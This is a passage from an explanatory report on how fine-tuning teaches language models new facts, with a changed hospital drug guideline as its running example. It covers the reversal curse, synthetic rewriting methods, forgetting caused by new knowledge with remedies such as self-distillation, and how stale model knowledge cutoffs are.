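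The training loss explains much of this. Training on "The first-line drug for this condition is B" makes "B" more likely after the name of the condition. Because the condition comes before "B" in the sentence, the model isn't trained to predict the condition from the drug. It may therefore answer correctly when asked for the condition's first-line drug, but not when asked "For what condition is B first-line?" Training on the sentence also doesn't directly change the answer to "What is drug A first-line for?", so the old answer may survive.

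*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the answer to a reversed question must follow from the original fact. The guideline supports the claim that B is the first-line treatment for this condition, but not that this is the only condition B treats, so a model that fails to infer the second claim has made no mistake.

Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem in facts from ordinary pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They suggest that web pages seldom mention the parent first. This test is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

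One remedy is to train in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, added a copy of each training text with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods helped only when the model had to predict, during training, the item that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one general record of the fact. The hospital's supplier therefore needs training sentences that lead from B to the condition as well as from the condition to B, which is a simple fix but adds work.

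### The same material in the prompt

Models can usually reverse a fact if the text is in their prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of documents with putting the documents in its prompt. On the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments, the model was almost always right with the documents in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

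The fine-tuned model scored near zero on a test with four names to choose from, where guessing would score about 25%. Fine-tuning had made some of the names more likely in any context, so the model chose them regardless of the description. The score therefore reflects this learned bias as well as the model's failure to make the inference.

Lampinen and colleagues also built a richer test from 110 categories of animals and objects. They wrote 2,200 short documents about the categories, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts in other documents. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better for reversals and for combining two facts. It gave little advantage when the documents contained only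 one fact about a category and the model had to infer everything else from it.

Based on this comparison, the researchers tried to improve fine-tuning by having a model read the documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set nearly matched putting the documents in the prompt on the celebrity test, and beat it on several parts of the richer test. Because the model had drawn these conclusions while the documents were in its prompt, the fine-tuned version didn't have to work them out from its weights.

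### What makes fine-tuning on facts succeed or fail

The usual advice is to fine-tune for style, not facts, and the first experiment in *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) seems to confirm it. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer in ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model could match the answers to the tones 96.3% of the time. When they fine-tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its knowledge cutoff, it correctly answered only 11% of questions on those articles.

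But the two tasks differ in more than subject. Learning a tone takes very little information, and its training examples look just like the test. To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues built about 350 datasets, fine-tuned nearly 700 models and gave each model six kinds of test, for a total of about 4,000 experiments. They allowed about 10,000 characters of training text per fact and used only test questions that a model without fine-tuning answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt contained the information.

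The form of the training text made a large difference. Question-and-answer pairs worked best on most tests, while Wikipedia-style articles were among the least effective forms. Pairs beat articles even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion. It made little difference whether the facts concerned real things, invented things or the character the model was supposed to play. This result counts against the idea that fine-tuning can teach a model about its own behaviour but not about the world.

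Numbers were harder to learn than names and categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact number, giving 912 donors, for instance, when the answer was 578. The name "drug B" is therefore easier to learn than the drug's dose, and a dose wrong by that proportion could still look plausible to a doctor.

The models also struggled to use a new fact as a step in reasoning, even when they could state it directly and had trained on examples of such reasoning. A model that correctly names drug B might therefore miss the change when a doctor asks it to review a patient's medication list.

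Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, tested the form of the training text in another way. They turned each of 126 facts about events in 2024 into a question with its answer, a sentence with a gap, a French-to-English translation exercise, and an exercise in converting text to a structured data format. They fine-tuned separate copies of several models on each form, then asked new questions about the facts. Before training, most of the models got 5% to 10% of the questions right.

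| Training exercise | Average share of facts retained |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | 48% |
| Filling gaps | 32% |
| Converting to structured data | 20% |
| Translating | 17% |

Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much understanding each exercise demands, but there is a simpler explanation. In a translation exercise, the French sentence in the prompt already contains the fact, so the model can produce the English version without storing anything. The loss on the factual words is low from the start, and the gradient on them is small. When the prompt is only a question, the fact has to come from the weights, so the model can reduce the loss only by storing it there. Likewise, training on prompts that include the new guideline can teach the model to follow a guideline it is shown, but probably does little to store drug B in the weights.

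Larger models retained more of the facts. After training on questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion weights, retained 38% and the largest, with 72 billion, retained 72%. Models were worse at using the facts than at repeating them. For the five models with separate results, accuracy after question training averaged 53% on direct questions and 24% on questions that applied the same facts in a broader context. Raghavendra and colleagues saw a similar drop with their 100 news events.

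*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested training on real documents, which are less tidy than lists of facts. The study used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and 468 questions about them. Continued pretraining of Llama 2 7B on the articles alone raised accuracy only modestly. Accuracy kept rising with the number of rewritten versions of each article added to the training data, from one to 40, and four different rewriting prompts worked better than one. At best, the trained model came within a few points of the original model when the original had the right article in its prompt.

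Some of that gain may come from training text that resembled the test. One of the four prompts produced questions and answers, and GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, had also written the test questions. Removing that prompt lowered the scores, but they stayed well above those from the unmodified articles. Llama 2 could also produce useful rewrites itself, so the rewriting model does not need to have been trained on the facts beforehand.

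### Turning a small text into a large one

Several teams have used rewriting on a much larger scale. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how each pair or group of three is related according to that document. A guideline that mentions drug B, kidney disease and pregnancy would yield a passage on B and kidney disease, another on B and pregnancy, and so on. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for each token in the source.

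The team continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the generated text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the documents. Each doubling of the number of generated tokens raised accuracy by about the same amount. Training on all 455 million tokens gave 80% of the improvement that came from letting the model consult the documents.

Results improved more slowly with plain paraphrasing, which the team attributes to a lack of variety. But *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that the researchers stopped generating paraphrases early, at 38 million tokens, once they saw a clear gap and a slower trend.

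In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to study each document. The model first proposes strategies, such as building a timeline, inventing a quiz or drawing an analogy, then applies each one to produce training text. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 obscure SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Each method below except the first used about 4 billion words of training text.

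| Training on the relevant Wikipedia articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Repeating the articles | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The original model scored 65.9% with the right article in its prompt, so training did as well as supplying the article. But a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 90.6% with the articles, so the small model missed much of the available information both after training and with the article in its prompt. On questions about company filings, the model trained with Active Reading scored 26.8%, while the original model scored 44.4% with the filings in its prompt. Many of those questions require reasoning, so the result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' findings.

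Recall also depended on how much else the model was learning. Adding four or sixteen times as many Wikipedia articles substantially reduced accuracy on the original questions. Lin and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by making the training steps 30 times larger and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles and generated a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article.

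A simpler method does as well or better. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use seven fixed prompts to have a model write about a text, for example by explaining its key concepts or writing a case study or a discussion between two readers. They applied these prompts to 200 short Wikipedia passages until they had 120 million tokens, about 4,000 for each source token. Training on this text raised accuracy on 974 questions from 31.3% to 91.3%, almost the same as the 91.4% the original model scored with the passages in its prompt.

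| Method and test | Generated tokens per source token | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, long documents | 350 | 39.3% | 56.2% |
| SPA, long documents | 350 | 39.3% | 57.0% |
| SPA, short passages | 4,000 | 31.3% | 91.3% |

The short passages are probably easier, so the table does not show that the higher ratio alone caused the better result. Within each test, the gains shrank as the amount of generated text grew. On the short passages, 22 million tokens gave 87.7%, and another 98 million added less than four points. Paraphrases alone reached 86.9% with 120 million tokens, much better than the EntiGraph experiments would suggest. Tang and colleagues also tested SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text. It scored highest when there was little generated text but levelled off at 74.2%, apparently because its outputs had become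 too similar.

### The cost of one changed guideline

Suppose the revised guideline is 10,000 tokens long, or about 5,500 words. At 350 generated tokens per source token, the supplier would need 3.5 million tokens of training text, and at 4,000 it would need 40 million. Training on this text would take little computing for a supplier that already trains models, since even 40 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the K2 Team used for SFT. Tang and colleagues also got good results from an open model that costs about a fiftieth as much to run as the one EntiGraph used.

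Checking the text is harder. SPA prompts the model to keep strictly to the source, but the model may still depart from it. At 250 words a minute, a pharmacist would need about 130 hours to read 3.5 million tokens and almost 1,500 hours to read 40 million. The supplier would have to check a sample or have another model check the text, and some errors about doses or exceptions could get through.

If the only change is which drug to use, much less work might be enough. The 10,000 characters per fact that Zhao and colleagues allowed come to about 1,700 words, which a pharmacist could check in a few minutes. The supplier could write questions in the many ways doctors ask them, add statements that lead from the condition to drug B and from drug B to the condition, and include some cases where choosing the drug is one step in the reasoning. But a new drug usually comes with a new dose, new checks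 and new exceptions, and each of these facts needs its own examples.

Even this may underestimate the work, because most of these experiments taught models facts that had no earlier answer to replace. Drug B has to replace an answer that years of web pages have reinforced, and the training needed to do this can damage the model's knowledge of other facts. If the committee later switches from drug B to drug C, the supplier has to write and check a new set.

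## How learning new facts damages old ones

Training a model on a new guideline that makes drug B the first-line treatment can make it answer other questions wrongly, including questions on subjects the guideline doesn't cover. If the model used to answer those questions correctly, it has forgotten something. Much of the research calls this hallucination rather than forgetting, because the user sees a confident false answer.

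### Sorting facts into known and unknown

The damage depends on whether the training facts are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

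| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer in 170 | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts that were in none of them. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. The size of the drop also depended on training time, because the model learned known examples faster than unknown ones. When the researchers stopped after five to ten epochs, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones beforehand made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs it had learned all the examples, and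 the unknown ones had clearly lowered its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly when training stopped early, and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

A simple formula fitted these results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the whole dataset, and $U$ is the same fraction for unknown examples. In a dataset that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by $0.5 \times 8.3$, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy did fall by that much, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from the training data, though the coefficient on $U$ there was only −3.0.

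Stopping early is therefore a poor remedy for the hospital's supplier, since it protects old facts mainly by leaving the new ones unlearned. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" has the same drawback. It raised accuracy on the questions the model answered to 61.8%, but the model declined about 41% of questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%.

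### The fall after the format is learned

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated learning to answer questions from learning facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts the model already knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other well-known facts held out of training. The model learned the question format within one or two epochs, when its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%, levelling off only when the model had learned nearly all of them. A copy trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%, so the fall came from learning the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

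Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had learned less firmly. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts dropped from about 64% to 43%. A hospital might see a similar drop for rarer conditions, which web pages mention less often.

This experiment used only isolated facts, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book. It doesn't show how damage spreads through facts that depend on one another, such as a guideline's recommendations.

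### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the damage. The first is that training on answers the model can't recall teaches it to guess, which is the habit Becker and colleagues tried to prevent. The second is limited capacity, with new facts pushing out old ones as the weights fill up. The third is interference, in which changing the model's answer about one thing shifts its answers about similar things because it represents them in similar ways.

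The researchers tested the two explanations by inventing places and training the model on which country each was in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The habit explanation predicts similar damage from both, and the capacity explanation predicts damage that grows with the number of facts, whatever the names look like. The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than about 4 points, even with a million places.

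They also made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces with fragments of identifiers, and trained on 10,000 facts for each kind. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal states for these names resembled its states for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy (points) |
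|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause, at least for a million short facts, and against a general habit of guessing. A model might still learn a narrower habit of guessing only when a name looks like a place. Gekhman and colleagues also found that the harm reached other kinds of question, which a guessing habit explains more easily than interference between similar names does. The explanations can all be partly true, but similarity clearly matters most in this experiment.

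Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a list of numbers $k_x$, its key, and each answer $y$ has a list $u_y$. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ teaches answer $a$ for a new subject $j$. The score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ then changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

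Angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects, and if it is zero, learning the new fact leaves the old one unchanged. Over many new facts, the risk to an old fact grows with the sum of the squared overlaps and shrinks as the lead its correct answer had over the runner-up increases.

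This account correctly predicts the order of the conditions but not the amount of damage in each. If the similarities in the table were the overlaps, a million identifiers should do as much damage as about 400,000 name-like places, but they did less damage than 10,000 such places. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative.

### Why a changed guideline is a hard case

Training a model on a new recommendation can also change its answers about related conditions. Suppose a new guideline replaces drug A with drug B for one condition, but A is still first-line for a related condition, where its score is 2 higher than B's. Training raises B's score relative to A's by 5 for the first condition. If the overlap between the two conditions is 0.7, B also gains 3.5 on A for the related condition. B then leads there by 1.5, and the model wrongly recommends it about 82% of the time. If the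 overlap is 0.2, B gains only 1 and A keeps its lead.

One guideline contains far fewer facts than these experiments used, so training on it might barely change a model's average score on general knowledge. The supplier would have to test for damage to what the model knows about related conditions, other uses of drug A and other recommendations for the same patients.

Similar wording also spreads damage. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and main subject. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of that group and tested it on the rest. In four further runs, they replaced the people in the questions about one attribute with people the model had never encountered. Accuracy on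 that attribute fell from an average of 54% to 25%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only 1.5 points, probably because the training data still included known examples of them. Accuracy on real facts from Wikidata fell from 19.9% to 16.4%.

Using a larger model did little to prevent the damage. Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model tested, lost about 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute after a single epoch. It is still small compared with the leading commercial models, for which these studies report no comparable results.

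Even a few unknown facts did severe damage when the training data had no known examples of the same attribute. This is another reason for the supplier to include unchanged recommendations in its training data.

Dang and colleagues then trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people and reworded the test questions to find out whether the damage depends on wording or meaning.

| Test question compared with the training question | Drop in performance |
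|---|---|
| Same question | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 5.9% |

Similar wording mattered much more. On average, performance fell more on questions that used nearly the same words to ask for something different, such as whether a birth year was even instead of odd, than on rewordings of the original questions. The researchers found that the model had begun to pay less attention to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. In medicine, for example, "What is the first-line treatment for this condition?" shares nearly all its words with the same question about any other condition.

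Replacing an old answer can do more damage than adding a new fact. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. The models largely kept the earlier facts when the later ones concerned invented subjects, but they also lost unrelated knowledge when the later facts contradicted what they had learned. This difference appeared with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. With full fine-tuning, contradictory facts took twice as many epochs to learn, which could account for some of the extra damage, but the LoRA training used identical settings in both cases. These are old models with at most 6 billion weights, and a thousand contradictions is a much harsher test than one revised guideline.

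Some of the facts a model seems to lose are still stored in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the ones that came back must have stayed in the weights.

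Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to new answers that all push the model in the same direction, which shifts its internal states for every subject together. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, there was a slow decline but no collapse. A training file in which every answer is "drug B" would be an extreme case of pushing in one direction. Kaplan and colleagues would not have found this effect, because they spread their invented places evenly across countries. A supplier that tests its model only once, at the lowest point of such a collapse, could conclude that the model has lost facts that are only hidden.

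### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

The easiest remedy in these studies is to finish training with facts the model already knows. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the known facts in from the start worked less well.

Kaplan and colleagues tried restricting which weights could change. The first four rows below show results for ordinary SFT, and the last adds self-distillation, which keeps outputs close to those of an earlier copy of the model.

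| Training | New facts learned | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. It could still learn the question format, so this approach might suit a supplier that wants to teach house style and keep the facts about drug B in a document. It may not carry over to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that models with 7 and 8 billion weights still learned enough new facts to cause forgetting when all the attention weights were trained, so they had to train just one of the attention matrices in each layer.

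Self-distillation allows the model to learn the new facts. The researchers first trained for one epoch on known facts, to teach the question format, and saved a copy as the teacher. They then trained on all the facts with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^{\tau}_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\middle\|\, P^{\tau}_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

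The added term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, averaged over $n$ token positions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the term's strength. The temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before they become probabilities, and a value below 1 gives more weight to the most likely tokens. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15.

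Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse. LoRA kept 83.4% of the held-out facts at best, and a penalty for moving the weights away from an earlier copy kept 80.9%. The model's ranking of plausible answers seems to be what matters. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, applying the added term to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens limited forgetting to about 3 points, compared with about 10 points when it was applied to 76 random tokens.

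Self-distillation helped less on ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. But ordinary SFT left accuracy only 2.6 points lower than before training, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

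Self-distillation may also work less well for a changed fact than for a new one, because the teacher's most likely answer is still drug A. Suppose the teacher gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05, ignoring all other drugs. With the settings above, the combined loss on that token is lowest when the model being trained gives B a probability of about 0.63. B would then be its most likely answer, but a chatbot that samples its answers would still output A more than a third of the time.

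One way round this is to let the teacher see the new fact. *MIXSD* (2026) has the model write its own training answers, one token at a time. Each token usually comes from the model with the correct answer in its prompt, and otherwise from the model without it:

$$y_t \sim \begin{cases} P(\cdot \mid x, \text{fact}, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\mu \\ P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \mu \end{cases}$$

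The method discards answers that are still wrong after ten retries and uses the rest for ordinary SFT. The remaining answers state the new fact in phrasing that is already likely under the model, so training on them resembles reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. In the sets of invented facts, between 27% and 42% of the tokens in the standard answers had a probability below 0.034% under the original model. With $\mu = 0.3$, the share was 3% to 8%.

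*MIXSD* includes the test closest to the hospital's problem. Three models had to learn 100 new answers in place of ones they had already learned, and ordinary SFT taught all three every changed fact. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model | Ability before training | After SFT | After MixSD | Changed facts learned with MixSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
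| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.5% | 7.8% | 17.6% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.7% | 35.3% | 76.0% | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.2% | 39.4% | 70.0% | 99% |

Ordinary SFT probably did not erase all of that ability. In a related experiment with invented facts, about half of the smallest model's wrong answers on a general-knowledge test contained an invented name from its training data. Nearly all the other wrong answers were short and gave no reasoning, like the training answers. Much of the loss therefore came from behaviour the model learned in training. Training on MixSD's longer, more natural answers avoids this behaviour.

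MixSD was less effective at teaching the obscure real facts in SimpleQA. After one epoch, the 8-billion-weight model answered 9.0% of the training questions correctly, compared with 16.8% after ordinary SFT. The test with changed facts also measured recall on the questions used in training. Its ability scores would not show whether the model had begun to recommend drug B for a neighbouring condition.

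## How trained knowledge goes out of date

A model's weights stay fixed after training, while guidelines, laws, prices and software go on changing. How much of its knowledge is out of date depends on how quickly a given kind of fact changes and how long ago the training text ended. Suppose half of a class of facts changes every $h$ months, and each fact is equally likely to change in any month, however long it has stood. After $t$ months, the share out of date is

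$$1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

If $h$ is 24 months, 29% of the facts are out of date after a year. If $h$ is 3 months, 75% are out of date after six months. These values of $h$ are only illustrative, and real guidelines change less evenly. A committee may leave its recommendations alone for five years and then revise a dozen at once. But the formula still gives a practical definition of "fast-changing" for someone using a model. Facts are fast-changing if $h$ is not much longer than the time since the model's cutoff.

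That time keeps growing for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff in January 2026, a release on 9 June 2026 and retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027. By then the model's newest training text will be at least 16 months old. According to the formula, 37% of facts would be out of date at that age if $h$ is 24 months, and 98% if $h$ is 3 months.

### Cutoffs of current models

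Most models are already several months behind on the day they come out, because developers need time to train and test them.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | August 2024 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | January 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 |
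| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 |

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the cutoffs for the newest Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the one for GPT-6 Astra. Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* collects the dates for Llama 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol from the developers' documents, along with GPT-6 Astra's release date. Its list had 20 models in September 2026, and Jozefiak could find cutoffs for only ten. The other ten included DeepSeek V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, so a hospital that chose either would have to estimate the cutoff by testing.

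A newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 cutoff as its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A model's knowledge can also stop much earlier in some subjects than in others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, 14 months before the stated cutoff, but doesn't list the domains. If they include clinical guidelines, the model was about 20 months behind on them when it came out.

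### Why a model can be older than its stated cutoff

Much of a model's training text may be far older than its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this gap using Wikipedia. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of its most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and tested how well various open models predicted each version. The version a model predicts best should be the one that most resembles its training text, and they called the date of that version the model's effective cutoff.

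Models trained on a dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, exactly when the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. In newer models, the effective cutoff matched the date of the Wikipedia copy less closely. The training data for RedPajamas included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019.

Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two features of the training data. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a series of large copies of the web, and each new copy contains many old pages. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's site, but copies of its text on other sites remained in the data. The model best predicted article versions from around January 2020, although its data ran to February 2023. Developers also try to remove repeated pages, but their filters miss versions that differ by a few edits. An article that changed slightly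 every month can therefore appear in the data dozens of times, mostly in old versions.

When the researchers tested three of the older models on *New York Times* articles, the effective cutoff matched the stated one. A newspaper publishes a new article when something changes, whereas Wikipedia's editors revise the old page, and copies of the earlier version stay on other sites. Clinical guidelines are more like Wikipedia, because each edition replaces the last while hospital leaflets and lecture notes keep quoting the old one. The method finds only the version a model matches best, so a model with an effective cutoff in 2019 may still know a good deal about 2022.

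Those models are old now, but recent ones also have uneven cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, tested Claude and GPT models with multiple-choice questions about events on particular days. The estimated cutoff for GPT-5.4 matched OpenAI's published date. Claude Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026, but its knowledge seemed to extend no later than that of earlier Claude models with a January cutoff. These are one blogger's estimates, and such quizzes tend to place the cutoff too early because training data contains relatively little about the most recent events. That bias should affect every model, though, so it probably doesn't explain why Opus 5 stood out.

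Shankar found the same gap when the questions were about versions of software packages. Programmers revise these packages often and sometimes rename or remove functions, so a model with old knowledge can write code for a version that nobody uses any more. This kind of mistake tends to be easier to notice than a mistaken recommendation of drug A, because a program that calls a missing function stops with an error message.

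### Old statements outnumber new ones

Even when the training text includes the new guideline, the old advice may appear far more often. Suppose 500 pages recommend drug A as the first-line treatment and 10 recommend drug B. If nothing else on the page distinguishes them, the model learns to give B a probability of $10/510$, or about 2%. If 20 new pages a month recommend B and none recommend A, it takes about two years for B to have as many pages as A.

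Real training data contains more about older research. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the open training data of the model OLMo 2 for the titles of medical reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that weighs all the studies on a question. The titles of older reviews tended to appear more often, which reflects how much longer their findings have had to spread. The counts don't show what each page said about the review's conclusion.

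Developers can counteract this by giving recent text more weight in training. Vladika and colleagues tested eight models and found that Llama 3.3 had the most current medical knowledge. They suggest that Meta may have weighted recent text more heavily, but Meta has not published enough about its training data to confirm this.

### Accuracy on questions from different years

If older facts are better represented, accuracy should fall gradually as questions become more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested this with Daily Oracle, a set of questions that language models write every day from news articles, such as one about the starting price of a new phone as of May 2024. The test used 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, the models' performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false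 questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. The decline was smoother than the researchers had expected, and it persisted when the models could consult recent news articles.

Some of this decline comes from the difficulty of prediction rather than from outdated facts. A model can answer a question about 2020 from memory, but it has to predict the answer to a question about an event after its cutoff. Daily Oracle therefore shows that models know less about recent periods, but not how often they give answers that used to be right. Measuring that requires questions whose correct answers have changed.

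### Outdated medical answers

Vladika and colleagues built such a test from Cochrane reviews. Many reviews appear in several editions, and the researchers found 512 questions for which the conclusion had changed. For instance, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update concluded that they may help a little. The researchers gave eight models each question without the review and asked whether the evidence supported the treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. Between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the outdated conclusion.

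That range is weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because a model choosing at random among the three possible answers would match the outdated conclusion 33% of the time. The models did poorly on the task in general, and two of them, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, agreed better with the latest conclusions than with the old ones. The results on the full set of 16,501 review questions are stronger evidence, even though most of the answers had never changed. Average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before it. The models' cutoffs can't explain this, since Vladika and colleagues put them all in 2023.

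The reviews also show that not all medical knowledge changes quickly. The 512 questions whose conclusions changed make up about 4% of the nearly 13,700 distinct questions in the collection. The true share must be higher, because most of the reviews never had a second edition, but two-thirds of those that did kept their conclusion.

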